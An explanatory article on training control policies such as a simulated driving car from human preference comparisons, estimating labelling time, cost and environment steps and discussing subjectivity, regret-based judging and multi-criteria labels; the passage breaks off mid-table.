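# Human preference labels for control tasks: labelling time, subjectivity, noise and environment samples in RLHF and DPO

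## How comparisons between pieces of behaviour train a controller

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system from people's judgements of which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. Its modern form came out of control, though most people who know the name know it from chatbots. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, fitted a neural network to the answers, and used that network as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. In robotics, the same idea has an older name, preference-based reinforcement learning. According to the review of the field in *SP3O* (2026), many methods from before 2017 needed conditions that a real machine seldom meets, such as a discrete set of actions or a known model of how the world responds to each action.

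Comparisons can replace the reward function, a formula that reinforcement learning normally needs to score every moment of behaviour. For tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which are Christiano and colleagues' examples, nobody knows how to write this formula. It would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a formula that only roughly captures the aim often produces behaviour that scores well without achieving it. Picking the better of two behaviours is also easier than demonstrating the task or scoring a single attempt. People can't easily demonstrate for a body unlike their own. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) add in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people struggle to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre, or even to put a number on how good one was.

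### A policy that acts ten times a second

The running example is a driving policy that Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train in a simulator in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that chooses an action from an observation. This one makes ten decisions per second of driving. For each decision, it receives 259 numbers describing the car and its surroundings and returns two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. One observation and the action that follows it make up one environment step, so an hour of driving is 36,000 steps.

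Suppose for a moment that a reward function did exist, with a small plus for each metre of progress and a large minus for a crash. The return of a drive is the sum of the rewards of all its steps, usually with later steps counting for a little less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1

Traffic varies, so the same policy earns different returns on different drives, and the goal is to maximise the average, or expected, return. A near-optimal policy has an expected return within a stated gap ε of the best possible. In RLHF nobody has written the rewards down, but the method assumes that the labeller (the person doing the comparing) answers as if a reward function existed.

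A segment is a short stretch of behaviour cut out for comparison. Two seconds of this car's driving make a segment of 20 steps. The computer stores it as 20 observations and 20 actions, and the labeller sees it as a clip.

### The loop

The 2017 system has two networks, a policy and a reward model that estimates how much the labeller would like each step. Three processes run in parallel to update them. In the first, the policy acts and learns from the estimated rewards. The second asks the labeller to compare pieces of that behaviour, and the third refits the reward model to the labeller's answers.

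The policy drives around the simulator, badly at first, and the system records every observation and action without anyone having to watch.

Software then cuts segments out of the recent driving and chooses pairs to show labellers. Choosing pairs at random is good enough, but Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and showed labellers the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

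A person watches the two clips, each one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments, and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. The system discards the pairs that can't be compared and stores each remaining answer as one preference label, with a weight of 1 on the better clip and 0 on the other, or ½ on each for a tie.

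Next the software refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far. The new model can score any step, including the great majority that no person saw.

Finally, the policy trains on the new scores. For the policy, this is a normal reinforcement learning problem, except that the reward keeps changing as labels come in. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward and which had worked with changing rewards before.

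The cycle then repeats, because a better policy gets into situations that the old clips never showed. When the same researchers collected all their labels at the beginning and none later, the policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) still describes RLHF as sampling comparisons of recent behaviour, fitting the reward model, and training the policy on it.

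Only the policy has to work in real time. It chooses an action for the car every tenth of a second, whether or not anyone is labelling. The labeller compares pieces of behaviour afterwards and can take as long as each comparison needs.

### From a choice to a reward

A label only records which segment won, whereas the policy needs a score for every step. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for extracting scores from pairwise preferences. Add up the reward model's scores over the steps of segment A to get a total R(A), and do the same for B. The model then assumes

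P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If A's rewards total 6 and B's total 5, the difference is 1 and the chance of preferring A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Totals of 106 and 105 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Labels therefore can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the learned rewards before the policy trains on them.

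The formula makes two assumptions about labellers, and either can be wrong. The first is that they answer with some randomness, which is large when two segments are nearly as good as each other and shrinks as the difference between them grows. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, calls such a labeller a "stochastic teacher". The second is that they judge only the sum of the rewards inside each segment.

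Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the formula assigns high probability to the answers people gave. The standard measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss = −Σ [ μ(A)·ln P(A preferred to B) + μ(B)·ln P(B preferred to A) ]

Here μ(A) and μ(B) are the stored weights, which are 1 for the chosen piece and 0 for the other, or ½ each for a tie. The earlier pair, with totals of 6 and 5, adds −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, to the loss if the labeller chose A. It adds about 1.31 if the labeller chose B and about 0.81 for a tie.

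Training follows the slope of this loss, so each label pushes the difference between the two totals by an amount equal to the weight on A minus the predicted probability of A. If that probability is 0.73, an answer of A pushes the totals apart with strength 0.27, and an answer of B pushes them the other way with strength 0.73. For a pair that the model already separates by 3, the expected answer pushes with strength 0.05 and the opposite one with 0.95, twenty times as hard. This stronger push is useful when the model is wrong, but harmful when the labeller has pressed the wrong button.

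One answer covers all 20 steps of a segment and does not indicate which steps made the segment preferred. The network has to infer this from many pairs, based on which kinds of step recur in the preferred segments. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) lists this problem as a general challenge for the field.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula can be replaced with an expression based on the probabilities that the new policy and a fixed reference policy assign to each answer. The policy can then be trained directly on the labels, as a classifier would be. Their experiments cover text sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, but no control tasks.

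### What control adds

The plainest difference between control and chat is the length of the decision sequence. When developers apply RLHF to a language model, they usually treat a whole reply as one action with one score. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contrastive Preference Learning* that this is a simplification even for chat, since conversations have several turns. Driving can't be simplified this way. One minute of driving is 600 actions, none of which matters much alone, and a crash at step 580 may have its cause at step 540. The learning algorithm has to work out which actions contributed to the result, and its estimates get noisier as the sequence gets longer.

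Chance also affects these comparisons. When a language model adds a word to its reply, the result is the old text plus that word, but when a driving policy turns the wheel, the next observation also depends on what the van in the next lane does. The same action in the same situation can end well or badly, so a labeller who watches two clips is comparing luck as well as decisions. Segments also tend to start from different situations, and Christiano and colleagues remark that this complicates the meaning of a comparison. A labeller may see a mediocre manoeuvre on an empty road beside a good one in heavy traffic, and has to decide whether to judge the driving or the outcome.

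Labellers also have to watch behaviour, which takes the full length of the clip, whereas they can skim a written reply, jump to its end or reread a sentence. Short clips can also leave out information the labeller needs. On the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained with real human labels failed to get past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to judge.

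The last difference is that a robot arm exploring many bad movements wears out its joints or hits the table, whereas a language model's bad replies only use electricity. Cai and colleagues note that exploration can take a system into dangerous states. Simulation removes the danger, and much of the evidence comes from it. The 2017 robots, the manipulation tasks of Hejna and colleagues and the cars of Cai and colleagues were all simulated. These results help practitioners estimate how many labels a task needs, but they are much less useful for estimating the wear and danger that the accompanying environment steps would involve on hardware.

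### Two budgets

Training a controller this way requires both human labels and environment steps, and the two don't scale together. Christiano and colleagues trained a policy for the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars, which the game itself doesn't reward. This took roughly 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or about 3,000 frames per label. The method was designed to separate the two because reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score. A reward model therefore provides the feedback in place of the person nearly all the time. The researchers estimated that this reduced the human feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude.

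Experiments by Hejna and colleagues show that the number of comparisons can far exceed the number of environment steps. One of their datasets held 2,500 segments of 64 steps each, or 160,000 steps in all. They labelled every possible pair of segments, which produced about 3.1 million comparisons without any new steps. Because people could not have labelled that many, they used a synthetic labeller, a program that judges segments by a known standard of good behaviour. They also ran PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a learned reward. PPO used another 3.84 million steps, which brought its total to 25 times the original data, but it did not consistently perform better.

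"Sample-efficient" is ambiguous in this field because the samples can be preference labels or environment steps. Theorists also count the two separately. Abdelkareem and colleagues, for example, describe an analysis with one bound on the number of preference queries and another on the number of steps. Which number matters more depends on the setting. In a fast simulator, steps take almost no time to collect, so labels are the main constraint. On a physical robot, both are hard to collect, and a policy that needs few labels but millions of steps may still be impractical to train.

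### The claim

Human preference labels are often described as a poor fit for control. In a paper that their project page lists as a NeurIPS 2025 spotlight, Cai and colleagues write that RLHF and DPO face three difficulties in real-time control: people must label preference data extensively; the labels are "inherently subjective and prone to noise"; and collecting good data and reaching a near-optimal policy often takes a substantial number of environment samples, which puts a considerable burden on human experts. These difficulties motivate their own method, which turns moments when a person takes over the controls into preference labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) argues for a different substitute on the grounds that explicit feedback, including comparisons, is mentally demanding and interrupts the interaction.

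Cai and colleagues cite support for each part of the claim but don't measure any of it themselves. Their experiments test the new method against eight others, none of which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of segments.

The citations fit the claims less closely than one might expect. The claim about labelling burden cites Rafailov and colleagues, who worked on language and remark that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The claim about subjectivity and noise cites Sadigh and colleagues, who propose comparisons because people find the other kinds of input harder to give. The claim about the number of samples has better support. It cites Hejna and colleagues, whose paper reports PPO's 3.84 million extra steps and says that earlier methods needed thousands of queries or a lot of pretraining. The same paper also trains simulated walking and hopping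 robots from existing recordings and only 100 or 500 human labels, and its method comes close to or beats the best rival on three of four datasets.

The claim may still be true despite its weak citations, and people who have labelled clips will probably have some sympathy with it. But the inference in its third part, from many environment samples to a burden on people, doesn't always hold. It holds when a person has to supervise every step, as in the training methods that Cai and colleagues work on. In RLHF, the Enduro policy played thousands of frames for every question a person answered, so a large step count there can involve very little human work.

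## Estimating the human time

Anyone who wants to train the driving policy from comparisons has to find people to make them. How long those people will be busy is mostly a multiplication:

human time = pairs shown × labellers per pair × seconds per answer + instruction + waiting

If a policy needs 1,000 labels and one person labels each pair in 4 seconds, the labelling takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

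The other terms increase this estimate. Some pairs are impossible to judge, so a labeller has to see more than 1,000 pairs to produce 1,000 usable labels. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), a crowd compared clips of a simulated walking robot. In the worst round, the most common answer for 27 of the 200 pairs was "cannot tell". At that rate, 1,000 usable labels take about 1,156 pairs, or 77 minutes. Adding five minutes for the labeller to learn the task brings the total to 82 minutes. If three people judge every pair, the total is about 246 minutes, or just over four hours, excluding any waiting time.

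### The 2017 figures

The 4 seconds is the middle of the 3 to 5 seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors took over the average pair of clips. The researchers collected 700 human labels for each of eight simulated robot tasks, which was enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They collected 5,500 for each of seven Atari games, with more mixed results. Teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips took 900 labels, and teaching a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg took 800, each with less than an hour of human time.

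The tasks with real labellers took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The upper figure looks slightly low, since it allows only 3.3 seconds for each of 5,500 labels. At 5 seconds each, they would take 7.6 hours. Each Atari clip covered 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 steps in 5,500 pairs of clips, or about 0.55% of the run's 50 million steps. This is consistent with the researchers' statement that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the interactions.

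Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

That calculation uses the wage of a person with no special knowledge, but the contractors did need some preparation. For the robot tasks, they received a short guide to what counts as good behaviour. The one-legged robot, for instance, should above all move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. For Atari, they first had to play the game for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. The researchers labelled the backflip and the other new behaviours themselves, and one of them also labelled two of the eight standard robot tasks because time was short.

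### When the labeller has to wait

An Atari run took about a day, and the five hours of labelling had to be spread throughout it. The plan was to reduce the labelling rate during training, so that labellers would answer about half as many questions per hour each time the number of completed steps doubled. In practice, the contractors booked slots in a spreadsheet and worked at uneven rates. Sometimes the server ran out of clips, and they were told to wait a minute and refresh the page.

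Uneven labelling probably affected the results. Christiano and colleagues attribute irregular progress on one robot task to one contractor who did not follow the usual schedule. They also list uneven labelling as a possible reason why human labels did somewhat worse than synthetic ones on most Atari games, because a burst of labels covers only the situations the policy is encountering at the time.

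People can spend longer waiting for clips than labelling them. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained a simulated racing car inside a learned simulator, a network that predicts what the car will see next. They compared their method with ReQueST, an older method that optimises each clip to make the person's answer as informative as possible. Each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compute. ReQueST's safest model, which also scored close to its best, needed 75 clips, so the person spent about 242 minutes waiting and about 102 minutes giving feedback.

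In their own method, a person drives in the learned simulator for ten games of about 30 seconds each, which takes 5 minutes. The software cuts all the clips from those games, so there is no waiting between rounds. However, none of the clips show the policy's own driving as it improves. The method works here because the driver can deliberately visit the grass and the sharp bends, and it would be harder with a body that people can't steer.

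### What a crowd costs

The number of labellers per pair can grow more than any other term in the formula. Metcalf and colleagues had 50 people judge every pair. They also collected labels for 200 pairs in each round, although training used only 100, to be sure of having enough usable pairs. The 2,033 participants gave an average of 138 judgements each, or about 280,000 in total.

At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, the labelling would take roughly 230 to 390 hours. This estimate uses the answer time of the 2017 contractors, and the crowd may have been faster or slower.

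The experiment trained walking robots on three tasks with 1,000 labels each. One person at 4 seconds per answer could have supplied those 3,000 labels in 3 hours and 20 minutes. The experiment used more human time almost entirely because it collected 50 answers per pair and twice as many pairs as necessary. It used a crowd to measure how far people agree with each other and with a synthetic labeller, which requires more than one person's answers. Someone who only wants a working controller doesn't need 50 answers per pair.

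A crowd also multiplies the instruction time. If each of the 2,033 people spent one minute reading what "walk" or "stand" meant, the reading alone would take 34 hours, even though at least one of them gave only a single judgement.

### Labelling live and labelling afterwards

People can't label decisions as fast as a control policy makes them. The driving policy makes ten decisions a second, while a person takes 3 to 5 seconds to answer one question. Scoring each step of one hour's driving separately would take 30 to 50 hours.

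In RLHF, people label recordings, so they don't have to give feedback during operation, and two people can even judge the same pair on different days. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* argues that explicit labels interrupt the interaction. This is a fair objection to feedback given during operation, but it applies much less to clips that people watch later.

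In TAMER (2009), a person watches the system as it acts and rates what it does, and the software learns a reward function from the ratings. COACH (2017) also relies on live feedback from a trainer. Christiano and colleagues point out that COACH learns only during episodes in which the trainer gives feedback, and that TAMER's tasks were ones where a good policy can be learned relatively quickly. Nobody could have watched their own Atari runs live, because the computer got through 50 million steps in about a day, which is about 930 hours of play at 15 steps a second.

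It can also be hard to tell which action a live rating refers to. Suppose the car starts drifting over the lane marking, and the rater presses the "bad" button 0.8 seconds later. By then the policy has taken eight more actions, and the last few may have been steering the car back. If the software attaches the press to the current action, it can penalise the correction. Shifting every press back by eight steps helps only if the rater always takes 0.8 seconds, and reaction times vary. Spreading the press over the last second or two is safer, but it also penalises some actions that were fine.

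This is the credit-assignment problem. Comparisons have it too, but the labeller's delay doesn't add to it, because the software records where each segment starts and ends. A labeller who takes 9 seconds to decide is still judging the same 20 steps.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) found that live feedback has some merit. In its experiment, 44 people each sorted crates beside a robot in a virtual workshop and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot kept enough distance. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, and the other 23 opened it whenever they liked.

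Prompted participants answered about 9 times in a session of up to 15 minutes, and unprompted participants about 5 times, with no credible difference in mental workload. But the unprompted answers were a much better guide to how safe people said they had felt. Of the prompted answers, 93% were positive, perhaps because the question came just as the robot had finished a delivery. The moment a person chooses to answer therefore carries information, which is missing when people only compare clips chosen by software.

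However, the yield is tiny. At 4 seconds an answer, a person labelling recordings could get through 225 pairs in 15 minutes. This comparison slightly favours recordings because the workshop participants had another job to do, but so would most people who work beside a robot. The researchers also had to exclude four other people who finished the session without giving any feedback.

### Longer clips and full rollouts

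Longer clips give the labeller more context but can take longer to judge. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, very short clips saved little time because people needed a while to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, answer time rose roughly linearly with clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, so tripling the length doesn't cut the number of labels needed to a third.

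For the driving policy, suppose the labeller needs six seconds of video to see why a car braked. If tripling the clip length to six seconds also triples the answer time, from 4 seconds to 12, the 1,000 labels take 200 minutes. Fewer labels should be enough, which would save some of that time.

The longest clips are full rollouts, which record a whole attempt at the task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that comparing full rollouts, as some earlier researchers had done, would take about ten times as much human time per answer as comparing short clips. If an attempt lasts one minute, watching 300 pairs side by side at normal speed takes five hours, the same as the 2017 estimate for 5,000 short comparisons.

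Expert labellers cost more per hour. Christiano and colleagues priced five hours of labelling at $36, but an engineer paid ten times the minimum wage would cost about $360 for the same time. Labelling would then cost about 14 times as much as their computing, and using fewer labels would start to look worthwhile again.

### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements of human time are scarce. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on robots that learn from preferences uses a known reward function instead of people because of the cost.

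Giving 1,000 labels takes about an hour, but researchers comparing methods have to repeat the labelling for every training run, because each run produces its own clips. Comparing four methods with five runs each means 20 runs, or about 22 hours of labelling at 67 minutes a run. Someone training a single controller only has to label one run, or a few if the first attempts fail.

Most published label counts are the number of synthetic labels, generated by a program, that a task needed. People may need to give more. On the 2017 robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better. Doubling a synthetic count is a sensible precaution, though the evidence is one human-labelled run per task.

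The best recent timings come from the racing car task. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured an average of 7.1 seconds per comparison, nearly twice the 2017 figure, and their best model of this kind used 500 comparisons, or 59 minutes of labelling. A second labeller averaged 6.4 seconds. Asking for a safety reason along with each preference raised the average to only 7.9 seconds. Times for individual answers varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.5 seconds around the 7.1-second average, so timing someone on their first ten pairs gives a poor estimate for planning a week of labelling.

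They also tried a quicker question, in which the person marks a single moment as good, neutral or unsafe. Each answer took 1.7 seconds, but the best model trained this way used 2,205 answers, which took 61 minutes. After about the first 20 minutes of feedback, the models trained on comparisons drove considerably better for the same human time, so seconds per label are not much use for choosing between kinds of feedback.

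Other recent methods used fewer pairs:

- In *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers did the labelling themselves. They watched 1.5-second clips of tasks such as a simulated robot arm turning a dial, and gave 20 or 100 labels per training run, depending on the experiment.
- For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 labels in total while a simulated robot learned to open a window. The software asked for 20 labels after every 10,000 steps. Each clip came with its total reward displayed as a rough guide, which probably made the job easier than it would be on a task with no known reward.
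- On a real robot arm, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected between 239 and 325 pairs for each of four tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table. Annotators watched videos of full rollouts and answered several questions about each pair, so the 295 pairs for putting toast on a plate gave more than 1,400 labels. Three of the researchers ran the real-world experiments, including the collection of preferences.

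| Study | Task | Labels or pairs | Length of video | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 per task | 1.5 s | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari | 5,500 per game | 1.7 s | Contractors |
| *CLARIFY* | Simulated robot tasks | 20 or 100 per run | 1.5 s | The researchers |
| *Residual Reward Models* | Simulated window opening | 400 | Short segments | Five volunteers |
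| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Simulated car racing | 500 | Short segments | A user familiar with the task |
| Torne and colleagues | Real robot arm | 239–325 pairs per task | Full rollouts | Annotators, several questions per pair |

Four recent studies mostly used hundreds of pairs per task, compared with 700 to 5,500 in the 2017 experiments, though four studies are too few to establish a norm. For the driving policy, a reasonable first plan would be 500 to 1,000 labels on short clips, at 4 to 7 seconds per label. This would take one labeller between half an hour and two hours, not counting instruction and waiting.

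Part of the time saving comes from human work done elsewhere. The 59 minutes for the racing car leaves out the 600 games that the researchers had already played to train the learned simulator, which is five hours of driving at about 30 seconds a game. *Residual Reward Models* starts from a rough, hand-written reward. Torne and colleagues started from a robot policy that others had already trained on a large scale, and for three of the four tasks they added between 100 and 148 demonstrations. The label count is a fair measure of the extra human time when such resources already exist, but labelling may be the smaller part of the work when they have to be made first.

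The real-robot experiments also give the best support for the complaint that labelling takes too much human time. To compare methods fairly, Torne and colleagues tried to collect as many labels for the ordinary approach, one overall preference per pair of videos, as for their own. They managed this for three tasks, with 800 to 1,625 comparisons each. For folding shorts, they stopped at 1,336 because collecting the rest would have been "prohibitively costly". The 2017 contractors made four times as many comparisons for a single Atari game, but each clip lasted less than two seconds.

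## Deciding what the labels should express

Before anyone labels clips of the driving policy, somebody has to decide what counts as better driving. In one clip, the car might reach a junction two seconds sooner but brake hard, while in the other it arrives later and stops smoothly. A labeller who wants a fast car will pick the first clip and one who wants a gentle car will pick the second, and neither is making a mistake. An answer is an error only if it goes against the labeller's own criterion, for instance because they missed the braking or pressed the wrong key.

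Extra labels help with errors much more than with differences in taste. If all labellers want the same thing and 10% of their answers are random slips, the slips mostly cancel out over a thousand pairs. If 40% of labellers want a different kind of driving from the rest, another thousand labels won't remove the disagreement. A simple agreement figure is not enough to distinguish these cases.

Labels can be subjective in three ways. One person may care about both speed and smoothness without having a fixed trade-off between them. Different people may want different behaviour. And people may judge a clip by something other than the sum of its rewards, although the Bradley-Terry formula assumes they use that sum.

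### What labellers are told

The short guides that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors largely determined what the labels expressed. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, contractors had to prefer the clip in which the robot stood upright and use speed to the right only to break ties. For the racing game Enduro, the ordinary instructions were to favour passing as many cars as possible, and a second set produced the policy that stays level with other cars. The two policies drive differently because the labellers applied different standards.

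Instructions can also convey aims that are awkward to write as formulas. In one task, a robot arm has to reach a dot, and labellers are told that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. If the reward were minus the distance, a clip spent half at 0 cm and half at 10 cm would score the same as one spent entirely at 5 cm. Minus the squared distance fits the instruction better, because it averages −50 for the mixed clip and −25 for the steady one. The labellers only had to follow the written instruction, leaving the reward model to learn a suitable formula from their answers.

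On two tasks, human judgement helped learning more than the task's own score did. Ant was the only robot task on which human labels beat synthetic ones, apparently because of the instruction to labellers about standing upright. The task's hand-written reward already had a bonus for staying upright, but it was simpler and less useful. In Enduro, a policy that acts at random seldom overtakes anyone, so it can learn little from the game's score or from synthetic labels based on that score. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. With their labels, the policy beat A3C and did about as well as DQN, two standard algorithms trained on the real score.

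The same benefit can't be relied on, since each result comes from a single run. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up, found synthetic labels more effective than human ones, even though one might expect people to help most in games that need a lot of exploration.

Labellers also can't judge what a video doesn't show. The standard robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces of the motors, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because torques aren't visible. On a physical robot, where torque wears out the joints, an engineer would have to put the penalty back by hand.

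### Judging the outcome or the decision

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge how well someone acted, and not how much reward the clip contains. They model this with regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. If chance plays no part, the regret of a segment is

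regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the best return that a perfect driver could still get from that moment on. The probability of preferring segment A over segment B has the same form as before, but with regret in place of reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

One of their examples is a car near a brick wall. A similar case, with made-up numbers, shows how far the two views can differ. In segment A, the car speeds towards stopped traffic but hasn't hit anything when the clip ends. In segment B, it starts in danger and swerves to safety, scraping a cone.

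| Segment | Sum of rewards | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: speeds towards stopped traffic | 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 − (2 + 5) = 3 |
| B: swerves clear, scrapes a cone | −1 | 6 | 7 | 6 − (−1 + 7) = 0 |

Segment A has 3 more points of reward than segment B, so the summed-reward formula gives it a 95% chance of being preferred. It also has 3 more points of regret, so the regret formula gives it a 5% chance. Most people would probably pick B, since A is about to end badly.

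Regret also accounts for luck. When results are partly random, Knox and colleagues count only the reward each action is expected to lose, so the right decision has no regret even if it turns out badly. They illustrate this with a gamble, which can be adapted to driving. A car can stay in its lane for a reward of 0, or switch to a lane that is jammed half the time, for a reward of −10, and flows the other half. Switching is the right choice if flowing traffic is worth 11, because it gains 0.5 on average, but the wrong one if flowing traffic is worth 9, because it then loses 0.5 on average.

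Whether flowing is worth 11 or 9, a labeller who always picks the clip with more reward prefers the successful switch to staying, and staying to the failed switch. These labels therefore can't be used to work out whether the car should switch, however many are collected. A labeller who judges by regret prefers both switches to staying when flowing is worth 11, even the one that ended in a jam, and prefers staying when it is worth 9. Outcome-based labels would be more informative if the choices were somewhat random, because how often people choose one clip over another depends on how far apart the rewards are.

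To find out how people actually judge, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and taught them a delivery game. The player moves a van across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and every move cost a small amount. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments, and the researchers kept 1,812 answers from 50 people.

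The regret formula predicted these answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% on the answer the person gave, so neither formula predicts individual answers well.

With about 180 labels or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal policies, though regret usually scored a little higher. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, regret led to them more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs purely to help the summed-reward formula, which did worse than moving at random without that batch. However, the van's moves involved no chance, so the human experiment doesn't test how people treat luck when they label.

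Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the labelling screen can influence which they do. The 2017 contractors had to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only the events they saw. Those instructions suit the summed-reward formula, but a contractor who took them literally would prefer the car speeding towards stopped traffic, because the clip ends before any crash. For the driving policy, "which car is being driven better?" is probably a better question.

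The software then has to interpret the answers in the same way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the software treats their answers as comparisons of summed reward. The software then learns how far each action falls short of the best available one, rather than the action's reward. This value is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Some training methods avoid the mismatch by building regret into their loss.

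### A drone and the person who wrote its reward

The best measurement of how far a hand-written reward can differ from a person's judgement comes from acrobatic flight. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) trained a drone to fly powerloops, which are continuous vertical loops. One person compared 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second simulator clips and gave 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

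Their method fits five reward models to the same labels. For every step, the average of the five scores is the estimated reward, and their spread measures how uncertain the estimate is. The predicted chance that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(difference in average totals / combined spread)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A leads by 1 and the combined spread is also 1, the prediction is 84%. If the spread is 4, the same lead gives only 60%. The policy also gets a bonus for behaviour on which the five models disagree, so it tries manoeuvres that the labels haven't yet covered. Before each refit, the software resets the model that did worst on the newest labels.

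Merk and colleagues tested the method in simulation with 1,000 synthetic labels and three runs per version. The method reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. The scores varied a lot between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The policies then flew a real 220-gram drone without further training, sending it 50 commands a second. One policy was trained on the hand-written reward, two on synthetic labels and one on the human labels, and all four flew continuous powerloops. The researchers also trained a policy to fly a vertical figure of eight from human preferences alone, without writing a reward for it, and it flew the manoeuvre on the real drone.

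The hand-written reward favoured keeping to the plane of the loop, moving along the circle, and avoiding jerky commands. Excluding ties, its ranking matched the person's choice on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, where chance would give about 50%. The same person had designed the reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the difference. Merk and colleagues conclude that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, including its smoothness and timing, and that these qualities are hard to write as a score for each step.

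That probably explains part of the disagreement, but some of it may have other causes. The software chose some pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and close calls lower agreement. The labeller couldn't see quantities such as energy use, and their view depended on the camera angle. Since one person judged each pair, the experiment can't separate a stable difference in taste from slips and changes of mind. It also doesn't show that the human labels produced better flying, because all four versions flew the loop and the labeller chose which version of the human-trained policy to use.

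A program that labelled pairs using this reward would still have disagreed with the reward's designer on about four in ten of the pairs where both had a preference, which is a reason for caution when testing with synthetic labels.

### Asking about several criteria

A labeller who cares about both speed and smoothness has to combine them in a single answer. If they accept a hard brake to save two seconds in the morning but reject the same trade-off in the afternoon, their labels conflict even though they saw both clips correctly. Torne and colleagues give an example from their toast-plating task, where the robot picks up the toast with its gripper in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and uses the spatula but drops the toast in another. Asking labellers which attempt is better overall will produce noisy labels.

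In Freeform Preference Learning, people instead judge which attempt is better on each of several criteria, such as hygiene, speed and damage. The reward model takes the video and the name of a criterion, and returns a score for that criterion alone. It is trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to each criterion separately.

The policy learns by imitating recorded attempts, both good and bad, with each attempt's scores included in the instructions, such as "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1". After training, the user asks for high scores to prompt the policy to imitate attempts that scored well.

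The labellers had less freedom than the method's name suggests, because the researchers fixed the criteria in advance for three of the four real-robot tasks. For the fourth, the toast task, labellers wrote their own criteria under 41 different names, which the researchers reduced to five for training the policy.

Torne and colleagues report an average improvement of 38 percentage points. Their abstract attributes it to four real and two simulated tasks, but the number comes from the four real ones, with 20 attempts per task and method:

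| Real-robot task | Separate criteria | One overall preference | Imitating successful attempts |
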